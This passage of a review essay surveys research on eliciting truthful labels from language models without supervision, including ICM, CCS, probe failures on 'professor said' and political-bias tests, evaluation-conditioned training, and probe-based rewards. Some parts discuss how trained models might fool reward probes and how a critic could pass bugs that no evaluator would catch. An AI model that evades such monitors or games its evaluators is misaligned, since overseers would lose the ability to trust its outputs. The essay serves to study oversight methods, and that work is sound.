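The claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" can each be paired with their reverse. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, there are four possible labellings. Two of them favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, so their labels are hard to predict from one another. The other two are the sensible labelling and its mirror image. The model assigns the sensible one a higher probability because it has already learned what "true" means, so ICM, unlike CCS, doesn't need anyone to choose between them.

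Nobody can score every possible labelling of thousands of examples, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label eight examples at random and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, giving preference to those with a logical link to labelled examples.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent combination for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
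5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search continues.

The last step helps the search escape a bad start. T begins at 10, so the search keeps 82% of changes that lower the score by 2. By the 2,000th step, T is about 1.2 and the search keeps 18% of such changes.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced. The table shows accuracy on test items. The CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two directions, both chosen using correct labels.

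| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one annotator per item) |

The Alpaca result concerns approval, because its test labels are majority votes of four people. It shows that ICM predicted the majority better than a model trained on individual annotators' choices did. The same caution applies to an assistant that Wen and colleagues trained from Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model with labels from a variant of ICM, because the assistant's scores came from another reward model. It scored about as well overall as an assistant trained with production-quality human labels, higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

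*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, found that the answer key had leaked into ICM's search on TruthfulQA. This weakens a result that otherwise looks like much better evidence, because TruthfulQA's wrong answers are ones people believe. ICM counted contradictions using information about which answers to a question share the same correct label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the search treated London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as all right or all wrong. A model that knows Rome is a capital can then reject all four. The leak probably explains only part of the result, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately when they removed the consistency rule.

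### Blog authors and poems about the sun

ICM most clearly outperformed human evaluators on a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the correct labels didn't depend on the annotators. Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, while ICM reached 80%, the same accuracy as training on the correct labels.

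These two figures limit how much ICM could have been copying people. Of every 100 pairs, the annotators got 60 right and ICM got 80 right. At most 60 of ICM's correct answers can be on pairs the annotators also got right, so at least 20 must be on the 40 pairs they got wrong. If its errors were independent of theirs, it would have been right on 32 of those 40. This assumes that the annotators' accuracy, measured on 100 pairs, holds for the whole test set.

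The annotators' labels were also perfectly consistent with one another in the logical sense ICM checks, even though only 53.8% of those they gave for training were right. The consistency rule alone would have accepted them, so ICM had to rely on the model's own sense of which posts belong together. That sense was already good. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy from simply asking the untrained model, 10 points more than Wen and colleagues had, perhaps because of a stray space in the original prompts. Over that higher baseline, ICM added only a few points.

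Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make ICM fail. They had a language model write pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and counted the sun poem as the better one in every pair. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing a pre-trained model has learned about good poems singles out the sun. They describe the concept as not salient to the model, meaning that the model doesn't readily use it to interpret the examples. This matters little for a personal preference, which the developer can state. It would matter more if the truth about a hard question were equally difficult for the model to pick out, because nobody would be able to supply the answer.

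Much simpler methods work nearly as well on these tasks. Shrivastava and colleagues had a model label some examples, put those labels into the prompt for the next batch, and enforced consistency between rounds. Fine-tuning on the results closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. Even random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the corresponding gap for prompting, so much of the improvement came from showing the model what the task looked like. When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 more points, while the label-free methods gained less or collapsed. The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and without correct labels a developer would not have known when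 to stop.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of ICM and related methods, including debate, in which they all optimize, at least approximately, for the behaviour that is most likely as a whole under the pre-trained model. This is also the behaviour with the shortest description in that model's terms. A correct theory can have a short description, but so can a misconception that pre-training text repeats consistently. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason not to expect such methods to draw out superhuman knowledge.

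### What a professor said

Standard tests may make label-free methods look better than they are, because truth is usually the most salient difference between the right and wrong answers in those tests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests where truth is not the most salient difference. They tried prompting methods, CCS, PCA, and a probe trained with labels on the easy task of comparing the size of numbers.

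In one test, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. The researchers added the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. In the weak-to-strong experiments, students copied an opinion in the prompt because the training labels rewarded it, but in this test no label rewarded agreement with the professor, whose answer was right only half the time.

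The methods failed worse on political comments. Each comment had two unrelated labels, one for whether it was factually correct and one for whether it was left-wing. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better. Even when the prompt clearly asked about factual correctness, almost every method's answers still matched the political labels better. In a similar test, the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, and all but one method matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better.

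Unbalanced training data caused a different problem. If every claim in the training set is correct, "Yes" is always the true answer, so subtracting the average "Yes" activation removes the difference between true and false along with the effect of the word itself. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse in that case. By the same reasoning, they should also fail when every claim is wrong, but they did about as well as with balanced data, or better, which surprised the researchers.

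In a more realistic test, the methods had to distinguish harmless sequences of computer commands from ones that downloaded and ran malware. With training sets that were 99% or 100% harmless, no method that used them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers, and not on those sets, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), the researchers' own summary, reports that the label-free methods were already weak on balanced data, partly because they picked up on length.

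The last challenge was to recognise questions with no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions and hoped for extreme scores on the maths and middling ones on the opinions. They measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths. This would be 100% for a method that gave every opinion the same middling score, and 50% for one that scored opinions exactly as it scored maths. Every method was below 60%, though some ranked the maths solutions well. One prompting method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, so a critic trained on those labels would have a political preference that no annotator had supplied.

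The two hopes in the title are to combine many probes, in case at least one tracks the truth, and to add labels from an easy task to the CCS loss. Both sometimes helped, but no method was reliable across all the challenges. Combinations of PCA probes were the only method to track factual correctness rather than political leaning, but toxicity still affected them in the other test.

The study didn't test ICM itself, only a method that needs less compute and produces similar labels, and its Llama models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. A newer model that works through the maths might be less influenced by the professor. But the probes had an advantage, because the researchers used correct labels to choose which end of each label-free probe meant "true". A developer with no labels might choose the wrong end, and might not notice a failure.

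### Asking for an ideal evaluator

Evaluation-conditioned training keeps the imperfect feedback but adds a description of the evaluator to every training prompt, then describes a better evaluator at deployment. When Harris and colleagues tested it on one-digit additions, it reduced agreement with wrong answers and raised accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%. Shuffling the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards removed the benefit. Agreement with wrong answers rose again when the test prompt described a more suggestible evaluator, so the models were using the description.

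In another experiment, on political bias, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on responses written from four editorial perspectives, two progressive and two conservative, with the perspective named in the prompt. They then asked the model for an "unbiased" perspective, which was not in the training data. An automated grader judged 64.8% of the paired responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training on the same data without the perspectives named. The original model scored 82.0%, so naming the perspectives avoided a little under half of the drop caused by the biased data. The grader belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the training responses, which may have affected the scores.

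This result provides little evidence about correctness, because "unbiased" lies between the perspectives in the training data, and a model could reach it by mixing progressive and conservative habits. An evaluator who never makes a mistake would be more accurate than every evaluator in the training data, and mixing fallible evaluators won't produce one.

Suppose a critic trains on code reviews labelled as written by students, junior engineers or senior engineers, and the developer then asks for the verdict of someone who never misses a bug. The critic might predict whether the code has a bug. Or it might predict what an exceptionally good engineer would say, and so pass a bug that no engineer would catch. Harris and colleagues describe the second possibility as using the label as a "key" to look up real evaluators, rather than treating it as a source of truth. They argue, with some uncertainty,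 that a model will give some weight even to a hypothetical description, because descriptions were informative about evaluators throughout training.

Both kinds of critic would earn the same reward in training, where every description belongs to a real evaluator, so which kind training produces depends on how the model generalises, as in Theorem 5.2. The addition experiment can't distinguish them, because anyone who resists flattery knows whether 3 + 4 is 7, and a perfect simulation of such a person would also give the right answer. A more informative test would use evaluators of different skill who all share one blind spot, such as a type of bug that the experimenters know about but none of the evaluators can see. A critic that flagged those bugs when asked for an ideal evaluator's judgment would have gone beyond simulating the people in its training data.

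Harris and colleagues also argue that it is easier to describe how feedback was given than to give feedback that reflects what one wants. That seems right when the developer knows what was wrong with the feedback, for example that the reviewer was in a hurry. A developer can't describe an error they don't know about, though the model might infer it from a general phrase such as "never misses a bug".

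### Rewards read from internal features

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to supply the training reward. Working at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, they trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. One probe finds factual claims in the text, and another uses Gemma's activations to estimate how likely each claim is to be false. When that probability is high enough, the model has to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, which makes it harder for the model being trained to fool them by changing its activations.

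With the best of 32 attempts at each correction, the complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Ten points of the reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from leaving the corrections in the text, which led the model to make fewer false claims afterward. The same monitoring reduced the original Gemma's false claims by roughly 31% without any training. The monitor caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those. Without corrections in the text, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original, so it hadn't simply become evasive.

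Gemma's activations contained better information than its written judgements. When the probes chose the best of 256 corrections, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded the corrections in writing. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,000.

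But Gemini with web search labeled the probes' training data, and essentially the same Gemini pipeline measured the final results. If a popular misconception dominates the search results, Gemini may mark it as supported in the training data and again in the final test. A probe that copied Gemini's errors would then score higher on this test than one that judged every claim correctly. The probes might not copy all of these errors, because they are small and can use only what Gemma already represents. But in the quirky models, whose activations contained both the truth and Bob's rule, the labels determined which one a probe learned.

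Prasad and colleagues checked the accuracy of Gemini's labels by hand. Any claims that such a check finds mislabeled would form a small disagreement set, and the probes' scores on those claims would show how closely they match Gemini's labels when the labels are wrong.
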